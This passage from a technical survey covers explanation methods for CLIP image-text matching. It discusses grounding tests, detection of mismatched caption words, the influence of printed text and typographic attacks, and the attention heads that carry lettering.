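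Their method, Flow-CLIP, adjusts each word's vector using the patches that match it better than average. It then measures whether the adjusted vector matches the image better than the original did, and adds the average change to the overall score. They left CLIP's encoders frozen and trained the adjustments on COCO, using altered captions as wrong answers. For comparison, they trained a version that adjusts only the embedding of the whole caption. These are the percentages correct:

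| Scoring method | ABC-6K | PUG:SPAR (generated scenes) | CLEVR (generated scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.11 | 51.04 | 48.11 |
| Adjusted caption embedding | 71.46 | 50.85 | 46.33 |
| Flow-CLIP | 78.34 | 55.05 | 56.12 |

Using the image to adjust individual words helped on all three tests, but accuracy on the generated CLEVR scenes remained only a few points above guessing. The CLEVR column comes from 449 pairs, though Flow-CLIP scored a similar 56.06% on a larger set of 4,449. A strong value for "red" on the red cube in an interaction map is therefore weak evidence that the model associates the color with the correct object.

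Real maps sometimes contain hints of a three-part match. In a picture with a clock and a sign, Baniecki and colleagues selected a patch showing the first letters of "town". This patch interacted strongly with another patch showing part of the same word and with the caption token "town". They suggest the three may act together, but the pair values are not enough to confirm this.

Adding terms for three parts would take a lot of computation. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 85,260 combinations of one patch and two tokens, and almost 1.9 million combinations of any three parts. Thies and colleagues prove that, for one common way of estimating Shapley interactions from random masks, the bound on the variance grows by a factor of n with each part added to an interaction, where n is the total number of parts. Here n is 226, so terms for three parts could need about 226 times as many masks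 as terms for pairs to keep the same bound.

Grouping words takes less computation. When Rymarski and colleagues treated "the right kidney" as one unit, the explanation linked the phrase to the correct kidney, but when they treated the words separately, it did not distinguish the two kidneys. The group's value still doesn't show how much "right" contributed. To find out, a user would have to change "right" to "left" and compare the scores.

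Masking also cannot test the effect of word order, because it hides words but never moves them. To explain "a dog chasing a man", FIxLIP uses scores for versions without "dog" or without "man", but not for "a man chasing a dog". CLIP does respond to order to some extent. Wei and colleagues tested it on COCO with sets of five captions that contained the same words in different orders. It picked the correct caption 47.60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out whether order matters for a particular photograph, a user has to score the rearranged caption as well.

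## Whether a word's map falls on the object it names

Researchers test grounding by comparing a word's column in the interaction map with a hand-drawn box around the object. With OpenAI's unmodified ViT-B/16, the strongest patch in the Integrated Jacobians map lies inside the box for 79% of the objects tested in COCO photographs. All the information Integrated Jacobians uses about objects comes from CLIP, so this is good evidence that the model connects many words with the right regions. However, the result varies greatly between kinds of object, and a map can fall inside a box for reasons other than the object's appearance.

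### Scoring a map against a box

Moeller and colleagues used two scores from a test known as the Point Game. They take the tokens that name an object, such as "frisbee", add up their columns and place the result on the image. Point Game Accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch with the highest value lies inside the object's box. Point Game Energy is the share of the positive attribution that lies inside the box:

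energy = (sum of positive values inside the box) / (sum of positive values in the whole image)

If the positive values for "frisbee" add up to 0.08, and 0.06 of that lies inside the frisbee's box, the energy is 0.75. The case still counts as a miss for accuracy if the highest single value is on the dog's mouth, just outside the box. Negative values do not affect the energy, so a strongly negative value between "frisbee" and the dog does not raise it.

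Neither score requires a cut-off. Many other tests first turn the map into a predicted box, so their results depend on how strong a patch must be to count.

Moeller and colleagues ran the test on three datasets:

- about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, for which they linked caption words to the annotated object classes with a dictionary of synonyms
- about 8,000 pairs from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, whose annotations already link phrases to boxes
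- 500 pairs from Hard Negative Captions, with short captions that a template generates from a list of the objects in the image and their relations

They kept an object only if the image contained no others of its class and its box was larger than one patch. The scores therefore measure how well the map for "dog" falls on the only dog in a photograph, but not whether the map for "the dog on the left" falls on the correct one of two.

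### How the methods compare

These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in per cent. The energy is the median over all objects.

| Method | COCO energy | COCO accuracy | Flickr30k energy | Flickr30k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| ITSM, hidden form | 29.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
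| ITSM, output form | 18.1 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 23.3 |

With Integrated Jacobians, half of the COCO objects had at least 72.3% of the positive attribution inside their box, and more than a third had over 80%. On the template captions, the median share was 57.0% and the accuracy was 65.0%. Patch size also affects the results. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has only 49 patches, reached an accuracy of 69.1% on COCO.

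All five methods explain the same model, so differences in their results come from the methods. Interaction-CAM simplifies Integrated Jacobians by using a single step and zeros as references, which lowers its accuracy on COCO by 24 points. Its strongest patch still falls on the object more than half the time, but well over half of its positive attribution usually falls outside the object.

The poor result for the output form of ITSM fits the inverted patch maps described earlier. Lee and Choi found that the patches on a described object tend to be unlike both the caption's embedding and their own image's class token, so part of the problem lies within the image encoder.

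### From sheep to snowboards

An average like this hides large differences between objects. Moeller and colleagues calculated the mean energy for each COCO class with the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, before any fine-tuning. It ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards, with bears and elephants also near the top and cell phones and baseball bats near the bottom. The standard deviations for sheep and snowboards were only 0.08 and 0.07, so the results for these two classes hardly overlapped. In one photograph, the map for "surfboard" had a negative value on the surfboard itself.

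Some of this spread may come from box size. Sheep, bears and elephants often fill much of a photograph, while phones and bats are small or thin. If a map spread its positive values evenly over the image, a box covering 40% of the image would get an energy of 0.40, and one covering 2% would get 0.02. *GeoSEAN* (2026), which describes a system for guessing the Southeast Asian country where a photograph was taken, warns about this bias and accounts for box area when comparing CLIP's attention with detected objects. Moeller and colleagues do not correct their class averages for box size, and their comparison of methods does not include a random map.

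Small objects have another disadvantage, because a map that spills over by one patch loses more of its energy when the box is small. Shankar and colleagues allowed for this by adding a one-patch margin to every side of the box. A two-by-two box then becomes four by four, with four times the area.

Box size can't explain all of the variation in scores, because fine-tuning the model on COCO captions raised the scores for most classes while the boxes stayed the same. Before relying on a word's map, a user should check how well their model does on that kind of object, with boxes of similar size.

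### Other objects and wrong words

A model that responded to the most prominent object for every word would do well in the Point Game whenever the caption named that object. To rule this out, Moeller and colleagues selected COCO images with at least two different objects, each the only one of its class. For each object's name, they added up the attribution to its own box and, separately, to the other object's box.

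The total was positive in 97.1% of cases for a name and its own object, and negative in 65.6% of cases for a name and the other object. Model A shows this pattern in the example of the dog and the frisbee. Model B, which swaps the words and regions, would have negative totals for matching pairs, but at most 2.9% of matching pairs had negative totals.

In about a third of cases, however, the word's total on the wrong object was not negative. Overlapping boxes may be one reason, since the box around a person holding a frisbee usually contains the frisbee too. The negative totals are also hard to interpret, because Integrated Jacobians may give negative values to neutral pairs. Repeating the calculation with boxes around plain background would help check this. If "dog" were negative on an empty patch of lawn as often as on the frisbee, the negative values would not show that the model treats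 the frisbee as a mismatch.

In the edited captions from the faithfulness tests, the word changes but the box stays the same. Attribution to the box usually fell when a wrong name replaced the right one, so the map depends on the word as well as on how noticeable the object is. In about a quarter of the template captions, though, the wrong name got at least as much attribution on the object as the right one.

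### Using negative values to find the wrong word

If wrong words tend to get lower attributions, one could search a caption for errors without knowing what the correct word would be. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, developed a method for this called CLIP4DM. It adapts GAME, the older attention-based heatmap method, and works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the CLIP score with respect to every attention weight A in the text encoder, and multiply it by the weight: R = A · ∂score/∂A.
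2. Average R over the attention heads and over the last three layers.
3. Take the values that link the end-of-text token to each token in the caption, and average them over the tokens of each word.
4. Flag a word if its value is below a small negative threshold, normally −0.00005.

GAME sets negative values to zero in the first step, while CLIP4DM keeps them. CLIP4DM gives each word one signed value for the given image. This first-order attribution can identify "bicycle" as wrong but cannot show which part of the image conflicts with it.

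Nam and colleagues tested CLIP4DM on FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which one noun has been swapped for a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "car". They picked the word with the lowest value in each caption. This was the swapped noun in 83.6% of cases with a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, and in 73.2% with ViT-B/32. ALOHa, which combines an object detector with language models and also uses correct reference captions, found the swapped noun in 40.0% of cases. On a similar test with a wider range of objects, CLIP4DM with ViT-H/14 found 71.6% of the wrong words and ALOHa found 45.2%.

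These tests are relatively easy because every caption has exactly one wrong word, and it is always a noun. Nam and colleagues also used 955 prompts that people had written for image generators, together with the resulting images. Annotators had marked the words that the image failed to match, and there could be several or none. Here the choice of threshold matters:

| Threshold (ViT-H/14) | Flagged words that were wrong | Wrong words that were flagged |
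|---|---|---|
| −0.00001 | 36.5% | 51.6% |
| −0.00005 | 48.7% | 23.1% |

Even with the stricter threshold, more than half of the flagged words were correct, so a negative value for a single word is a reason to look at the image again but is weak evidence of an error alone. The method did best on nouns. It found only 7.6% of the wrong numbers and 13.0% of the wrong prepositions, which fits CLIP's known weakness at counting and spatial relations. It also tended to flag backgrounds and small objects that were in the image, such as a wooden floor and some distant birds.

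In one comparison, they removed each word in turn instead of using gradients, and picked the word whose removal raised the score most. This measures a word's effect on the score directly, but it found the wrong word in only 56.6% of cases on the test with the wider range of objects, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM. Removing a word can leave an ungrammatical caption, and a wrong noun may still raise the score if it resembles the right one. The method that best describes the effect of removing a word is therefore not necessarily the most useful for finding errors.

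### Four photographs in one image

Baniecki and colleagues built a test in which the right region for each word is known in advance. Each image combines four ImageNet photographs of different things, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with one in each quarter. The caption names between one and four of them. They used ten such combinations with 50 images each, or 500 images for each caption length.

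Their score, pointing game recognition, treats a value as correct if it is positive between a word and its own quarter or negative between a word and another quarter. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct ones, divided by the sum of all absolute values. Suppose the values for "cat" total 0.06 on the cat, 0.01 on the banana, −0.02 on the tractor and −0.01 on the ball, and no quarter mixes positive and negative values. The absolute values of the correct ones add up to 0.09 out of 0.10, so the score is 0.9.

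These are the average scores for OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

| Method | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
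| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first four methods are first-order, so each gives the same heatmap for every word. This explains most of their decline. If all the heatmap's values are positive and the caption names all four things, each patch is right for one word and wrong for the other three, so the score is 0.25 however well the heatmap outlines the objects. Such a heatmap can score at most 0.50 with two words and 0.33 with three. Shapley and Banzhaf values do slightly better because some of them are negative, and a negative patch counts as right for three of the four words. A single heatmap can't show which word goes with which object, but it may still represent the importance of each patch correctly.

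Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random explanation, which is correct if the values are positive and spread evenly over the image. If the values had random signs, about half of those in each quarter would count as correct, and the score would be about 0.5. Interaction maps contain both signs, so 0.5 is the better comparison for them. Scores of 0.81 to 0.92 are still far above it.

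Integrated Jacobians did worse than FIxLIP on one-word captions but better on longer ones. With the larger ViT-B/16 and four words, it scored 0.87, while the versions of FIxLIP scored between 0.77 and 0.81. FIxLIP did better on the faithfulness correlation. The composite test uses only the values between patches and words, so leaving out everything else does not lower the Integrated Jacobians score.

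A higher score in this test does not necessarily mean a more faithful map, because the test assumes that the model matches every word with the right quarter. If the model sometimes matches "cat" partly with the tractor, a perfectly faithful map would score below 1. The gap between 0.92 and 0.86 could therefore mean that Integrated Jacobians estimates the pairs more accurately, or that it leaves out some of the model's actual mistakes.

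The same difficulty arises when the method stays the same and the model changes. Baniecki and colleagues used FIxLIP to compare CLIP with SigLIP 2 and its predecessor SigLIP:

| Model | Size | 1 word | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-B/32 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP | ViT-B/16 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
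| SigLIP | ViT-L/16 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-L/16 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

They conclude that SigLIP 2 can be explained more faithfully than CLIP. Its higher scores could also mean that it matches words to regions better, which is plausible because its training included more than the contrastive task. However, the largest SigLIP 2 model had no clear advantage over the original SigLIP of the same size.

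The comparison also uses fewer images than the one between methods. For the SigLIP models, Baniecki and colleagues left out captions with "goldfish" or "ipod", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. That leaves only three of the ten combinations for four-word captions.

### When a hit or a miss misleads

A box contains more than the object. The box around a snowboard held at an angle is mostly snow or sky, and a map that highlights the snow or sky counts as a hit. Even when the strongest patch is on the object itself, the model may be responding to only one part of it, or to something attached to it.

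A map can also fall on the right object when the model misclassifies it. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) describes a photograph of a jaguar that CLIP classified as a cheetah. The map for "cheetah" was on the animal, so CLIP had used the right region but confused two similar species. The Point Game cannot detect this kind of error because it uses only words that correctly describe the image.

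Agarwal and colleagues produced this map by grouping patches with similar vectors, blocking one group at a time, and recording how much the score fell. In deletion tests on ImageNet, their method identified important regions better than Grad-ECLIP, with an area under the curve of 0.18 compared with 0.25 (lower is better). They then compared the maps for CLIP's wrong answers with automatically drawn outlines of the objects. About 47% of the errors on ImageNet were confusions between similar-looking classes with the map on the object, while 9% came from the background.

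In Shankar and colleagues' example, the map for "the boy will eat" fell on a cake that none of those words names. To test the effect of the verb, they compared two captions for each of 18 pictures, such as "the boy will eat the cake" and "the boy will move the cake". They rescaled the positive values to add up to 1, added up the columns before the final noun, and measured how much more attribution the cake received than the other objects on average. Across four CLIP models, the more specific verb raised this difference by 0.267. Both captions end in "cake", so the noun's influence on the final caption vector cannot explain the effect. As they acknowledge, the models may have learned that eating and cakes often occur together. In the Point Game, a map that fell on the cake because of such an association would count as a hit.

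A map that misses the object is just as ambiguous. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but the map highlighted the surrounding water. The Point Game would count this as a failure. If CLIP did use the water, though, the map is faithful, and a map on the bird would have hidden that use. Moeller and colleagues likewise found that many of their worst scores came from scenes whose objects usually appear together.

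Other misses may come from the explanation method or from an error in running it. Shankar and colleagues excluded a fifth CLIP model because its maps gave the target object negative attribution as soon as the verb appeared. They suspected a problem with that model or with their software, but left the cause for later work. For a single photograph, a user can investigate a miss by covering the highlighted region and the named object in turn. If covering the water lowers the score for "water ouzel" more than covering the bird does, the map is probably right about what the model used.

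## When the match comes from text printed in the image

In the photograph where FIxLIP links the token "doll" most strongly to the printed word "dollar", the interaction map may be accurate. If CLIP responds to the letters, the patch containing them should get a high value, and a map that assigned that value to the doll instead would be unfaithful. But the high value doesn't show that CLIP recognised a doll. The word "dollar" begins with "doll" but has an unrelated meaning, so the match probably comes from the spelling, and the same lettering might raise the score of a picture with no doll in it.

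The "town" sign mentioned earlier is harder to interpret because, as Baniecki and colleagues suggest, two patches of its lettering may act together with the caption token "town". The Integrated Jacobians map has no cells for pairs of patches, so it could not show any dependence between the two halves of the word. Covering the whole word is therefore a better test of such a match than covering only the strongest patch.

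### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

When a caption repeats text printed in its image, reading that text helps CLIP match the two during training. For a photograph of a book cover, the title distinguishes the right caption from thousands of others far better than "a blue paperback" would.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. They ran a text-recognition program on every image and found text in 54.6% of them, including posters, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides. In 61% of the images with text, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image. Allowing small differences in spelling, because the program sometimes misread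 letters, raised this to 30.5%.

LAION's filtering may have increased these figures. Its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs that scored below 0.28. If that model already favoured captions that repeat printed text, the filter passed more of them on to later models. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, a collection of captioned web images selected by rules instead of CLIP scores. In CC12M, 37.1% of images contained text, and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the image. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

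### Removing the text

To find out how much printed text contributes to the CLIP score, Lin and colleagues erased it from the images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They did this once for all text and once for only the words that the caption repeats. As controls, they erased text-shaped areas borrowed from other images. These are the mean scores from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, with the captions unchanged:

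| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.3223 |
| Images with text, unchanged | 0.3358 |
| All text removed | 0.2974 |
| Control for all text | 0.3260 |
| Only words repeated in the caption removed | 0.2993 |
| Control for repeated words | 0.3341 |

Removing all text lowered the score by 0.038, and removing random areas lowered it by 0.010. That leaves a drop of about 0.029 that damage to the picture does not explain. The same calculation gives about 0.035 when only the words that also appear in the caption are removed, although less of the image is missing. The effect therefore comes almost entirely from these words. It is large for a score that typically lies between 0 and 0.4.

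The control may be too strict, because text often appears in similar places, such as along the bottom edge, and a borrowed area can cover some of the image's own text. However, LAION kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly, and pairs with matching text were more likely to pass. The average drop would therefore probably be smaller for a collection such as COCO, where people wrote captions for everyday photographs.

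An average also hides the fact that some images scored higher once the text was gone. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, where the lettering had nothing to do with the caption and lowered the score. In an interaction map, such lettering could have negative values with words that describe the image correctly.

### Training with more or less repeated text

Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B. With 12 million pairs each, the models classified these percentages of ImageNet photographs correctly:

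| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| No text in any image | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Text in every image | 12.9 | 12.9 |

The models trained only on images containing text were the best at matching a printed word with the same word in a caption, but they learned much less about objects.

Text in training images does not lower accuracy by itself. In a smaller experiment with three million pairs, every image contained text, but Lin and colleagues varied the share of the caption's words that appeared in the image. When none did, a ViT-B reached 13.2% on ImageNet, about the same as with randomly selected pairs (13.1%). Accuracy fell to 2.9% when at least 30% of the words appeared in the image, and to 1.3% when all of them did. Captions with more overlap were also shorter on average, so some of the loss may come from the model having less text to learn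 from. But the drop at 30% is so steep that the overlap is more likely to be the main cause.

Most models need some ability to read, so removing all text from the training images is a crude solution. Lin and colleagues tried it by training a model on about 107 million carefully selected pairs of text-free images and captions. The model responded much less to printed words and reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on four times as much data.

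### Objects with the wrong word beside them

When printed text and object agree, the score alone can't show which one the model used. Researchers separate them by putting a wrong word in the picture, which they call a typographic attack. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The model must choose between the object's name and the handwritten word by comparing their CLIP scores. A matching set of images has the handwriting painted over in the colour of the note, so only the text differs.

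Across 99 models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The differences between models are large:

| Model and training data | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, choosing the handwritten word more often than the object. SigLIP did better but was still wrong on almost one photograph in five. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes the problem as still open for both model families. In its simulations, printed labels led a CLIP-based household robot to the wrong object in 67.8% of 59 episodes.

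The results also support the suspicion about filtering by CLIP score. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models that differ only in their training data. The model trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, chose the object in 88.7% of the attacked photographs, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on the part of CommonPool with high CLIP scores. However, a model trained on unfiltered data may also be worse at reading simply because it is worse at most tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate repeated text as the cause.

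The image encoder retains information about the object even when the image contains a misleading word. The LLaVA models combine OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, at a higher resolution, with a language model that answers questions. That encoder alone was right in 33.9% of the attacked photographs, while the largest LLaVA model in the test was right in 84.9%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must still contain the information that the object is a clock. LLaVA uses the patch vectors, whereas the CLIP score depends only on the class token. The CLIP score's errors therefore come partly from what reaches the class token.

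### The attention heads that carry lettering

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how information about printed words reaches CLIP's class token. They overlaid wrong words on ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the word from the class token's vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. At the last layer, a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

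Hufe and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of the class token's attention to patches went to that strip. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. In ViT-B, the most extreme one also responded to some photographs that were supposed to have no text. When they inspected these photographs, they found watermarks and copyright notices.

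Attention alone would be weak evidence that the selected heads pass on information about lettering, so Hufe and colleagues changed it. In each of these heads, they set the share of attention that the class token gives to itself and scaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest. The printed word determined the answer less often as they moved attention away from the patches, and became more influential as they moved attention towards them. These heads therefore carry information about lettering to the class token.

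Switching off a small number of attention heads removes much of the effect. Hufe and colleagues switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B. Accuracy on photographs with wrong words rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed about the same (74.4% before, 75.0% after). However, the model became worse at reading. When it had to pick the word shown in an image from a short list, its accuracy fell by 30.5 points to 25.0%.

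Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They trained a separate network to break each head's output into features, most of which are inactive for any given image. Two measurements then distinguish lettering from objects:

- How similar are the images that activate a feature? A feature for mallards responds to pictures that look alike. One for a certain string of letters responds to pictures that have little in common except the text.
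- How much of the feature's activation comes from patches with text? They measure this with gradients on images to which they have added words at known positions.

In the last fifth of the network, the two measurements largely picked out the same heads. Liu and colleagues then made the class token attend only to itself in those heads. The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The last three columns show accuracy on sets of photographs with misleading words on sticky notes.

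| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

These figures are for their method with the heads chosen using the second measurement. The adaptive version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also reports better object recognition after reweighting or switching off attention linked to text, both in CLIP and in larger models that answer questions about images.

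None of these interventions fully restores accuracy. Hufe and colleagues compared theirs with a much simpler one, which runs a text detector and blurs any text it finds. Blurring did better at every model size. For the ViT-G model, accuracy on photographs with wrong words was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with the heads switched off. Some of the lettering's influence must therefore come through parts of the model other than those heads.

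The depth of these heads affects what interaction maps show. The most extreme head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12. Integrated Jacobians usually starts near the end of the network, after that head has already added information about the lettering to the class token, which has no square on the patch grid. A heatmap could therefore show little on a sign even though the sign affected the score. FIxLIP avoids this problem because it hides the pixels themselves.

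### Logos, arrows and numbers

Printed text can also lead CLIP to give two images similar embeddings, with no caption involved. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP, the relevance-propagation method mentioned earlier, to explain why CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder gave similar embeddings to two photographs of garbage trucks. BiLRP attributed the similarity to a logo with text in the lower left corner of both images. For two other encoders, which had learned from images alone, it attributed the similarity to the trucks.

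Kauffmann and colleagues then tested whether the logo mattered in practice. They trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and it was right 85.0% of the time. When they inserted the logo into every image, accuracy fell to 80.5%. When they also removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.0% even with the logo present. The classifier used the logo, but still recognised most trucks when the logo was no longer informative.

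In medicine, the same behaviour is more worrying because people routinely write on scans. Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images. The model matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients through annotations in both images. A classifier built on its embeddings was 88.6% accurate overall, but 75.2% accurate on the part of the data that came from many different sources, where it wrongly labelled 40% of the negative cases as COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the annotations, although images from so many sources differ in other ways too.

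Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based model for skin lesions by adding misleading words to the photographs. On one dataset, its accuracy at telling benign from malignant lesions fell from 77.8% to 55.2%. Switching off the attention heads that respond to lettering raised it to 70.9%.

Rymarski and colleagues found similar connections with ParseFIxLIP, their version of FIxLIP that groups related words. In one scan, the caption word "arrow" interacted strongly with a red arrow pointing at a problem in the spine. That grounding is correct, but a radiologist would have little use for it. The result for a breast scan was more concerning, because an arrow pointing to a nodule contributed more to the match with "nodule" than the nodule did, even though both were visible in separate patches.

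Rymarski and colleagues also turned a scan of a liver abscess upside down. The score fell from 0.459 to 0.306, and the numbers printed on the scan became the main contributors. The numbers could have moved to the top only because the match with the anatomy disappeared, while their own match stayed the same. These single examples do not show how often the match comes from printed text, but Rymarski and colleagues consider them reason enough to interpret the model's outputs with extreme caution.

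### Reading that the caption calls for

A match with printed text can be correct. If a caption describes "a sign that says town", the word "town" refers to the lettering, so a map that links the word to the lettering shows correct grounding. The same goes for brand names, slogans and book titles. A closed jar labelled "honey" is a less clear case, because the caption word refers to the contents, but the label may be the only evidence of them.

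Lin and colleagues' experiments show that a model that cannot read text in images is worse at matching them to captions that mention that text. They trained BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions, on three million image-caption pairs chosen in different ways. Given captions that mention text in the picture, it ranked the correct image first in 70.1% of cases after training on images with text and in 31.8% after training on images without. For ordinary COCO captions, training on images without text gave the better result, 50.0% compared with 42.9%.

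One way to distinguish reading from a shortcut is to ask whether the caption would still be true if only the lettering were removed. "A sign that says town" would become false, so the score should fall. "A red apple on a table" would still be true without the sticker on the apple, so a large drop means that the score depended on something the caption doesn't mention. That may be fine for someone searching for product photographs, where labels can help, but a radiologist would not want the score to depend on an arrow instead of the nodule.

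### Checking a map for printed text

Combining these experiments gives a check that a user can run on a single image and caption:

1. Find the text with a text detector, and mark every patch that contains any of it. Look at the image as well, because detectors miss small, stylised or crowded lettering.
2. In the column for the word of interest, add up the positive values on the marked patches and divide by the sum of all positive values. Compare the result with the share of patches that contain text.
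3. Remove the text. If it is on a label, fill the label with its own colour so that only the writing disappears. Then make several control images, each with areas of the same size and shape removed from places without text.
4. Compute the score for each version with the same caption, and subtract the score without text from the average score of the controls.
5. Compute a new interaction map for the image without text.

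In an invented example, a photograph shows an apple with a sticker reading "apple". The lettering covers 6 of 196 patches, or 3%. If the positive values for "apple" add up to 0.08 and 0.05 of that is in those six patches, their share is 63%. That is a reason to go on to the third step, but the share alone could mislead because the patches also show some of the apple's skin. The controls should therefore include other areas of the apple.

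Suppose the scores come out as follows:

| Image | "A red apple on a table" | "A red pear on a table" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the controls | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Text removed | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The lettering adds 0.05 to the score of the original caption but only 0.01 to the score of the pear caption, so 0.04 comes from the combination of the lettering and the word "apple". This 0.04 is the same four-term difference that defines an interaction in FIxLIP, computed for the whole piece of text at once and with everything else visible.

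The new map shows which regions still contribute to the match. If the values for "apple" now fall on the fruit, the model had evidence from both the fruit and the lettering. If they are small and scattered, the match probably depended on the lettering.

The model may still use the text even if the fourth step shows only a small difference. If either the fruit or the lettering is enough for a high score, removing one of them changes little. To test for this, the user can write a different word on the sticker, as in the SCAM photographs. If writing "taxi" makes the caption "a taxi" score higher than "a red apple", the model gives the lettering more weight than the fruit when the two conflict.

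## When the match comes from habits of the captions

A word can match something other than the object it names, even in a photograph without lettering. Most photographs whose captions mention a snowboard also show snow, so a model can learn to match "snowboard" with a white slope. Such a regularity is a caption habit, and it lets a word match a scene even when the model has not found the object the word names.

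If CLIP has learned from its training captions to associate the word "snowboard" with snow, a faithful map for that word highlights the snow. But a map can also highlight the snow because the board is thinner than an image patch or because the explanation method is flawed. Few experiments compare the maps with the training captions, so most of the evidence for caption habits is indirect.

### How a word comes to match a scene

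The training loss favours scenes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 33 photographs in a batch of 32,768 pairs show snowy slopes. For one of these photographs, a model that recognises only the slope can narrow the candidates from 32,768 captions to 33. If it divides its probability evenly among those 33, the loss for that image falls from log 32,768 ≈ 10.4 to log 33 ≈ 3.5. If ten of the 33 captions mention a snowboard, recognising the board as well lowers the loss only to log 10 ≈ 2.3.

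Finding the slope therefore lowers the loss by 6.9, and finding the snowboard lowers it by another 1.2. The snowboard helps only because the batch also contains slopes without one.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly two words go together in captions:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the share of captions that contain both words. Suppose a million captions include 2,000 with "snowboard", 10,000 with "snow" and 1,000 with both. If the two words appeared independently, we would expect only 20 captions to contain both, so the PMI is log(1,000/20) = log 50 ≈ 3.9.

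*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy rises with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the concepts in a picture, a measure of how much more often they occur together in training captions than chance would predict. In one experiment, pasting in a small image of an object that captions rarely mention alongside the main one reduced classification accuracy by up to 10%. LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image encoder, also tended to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, regardless of the correct answer. These results link errors to word co-occurrence in training captions, but because they measure only accuracy, they do not show which image region a word matches.

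### Scenes in which the maps miss

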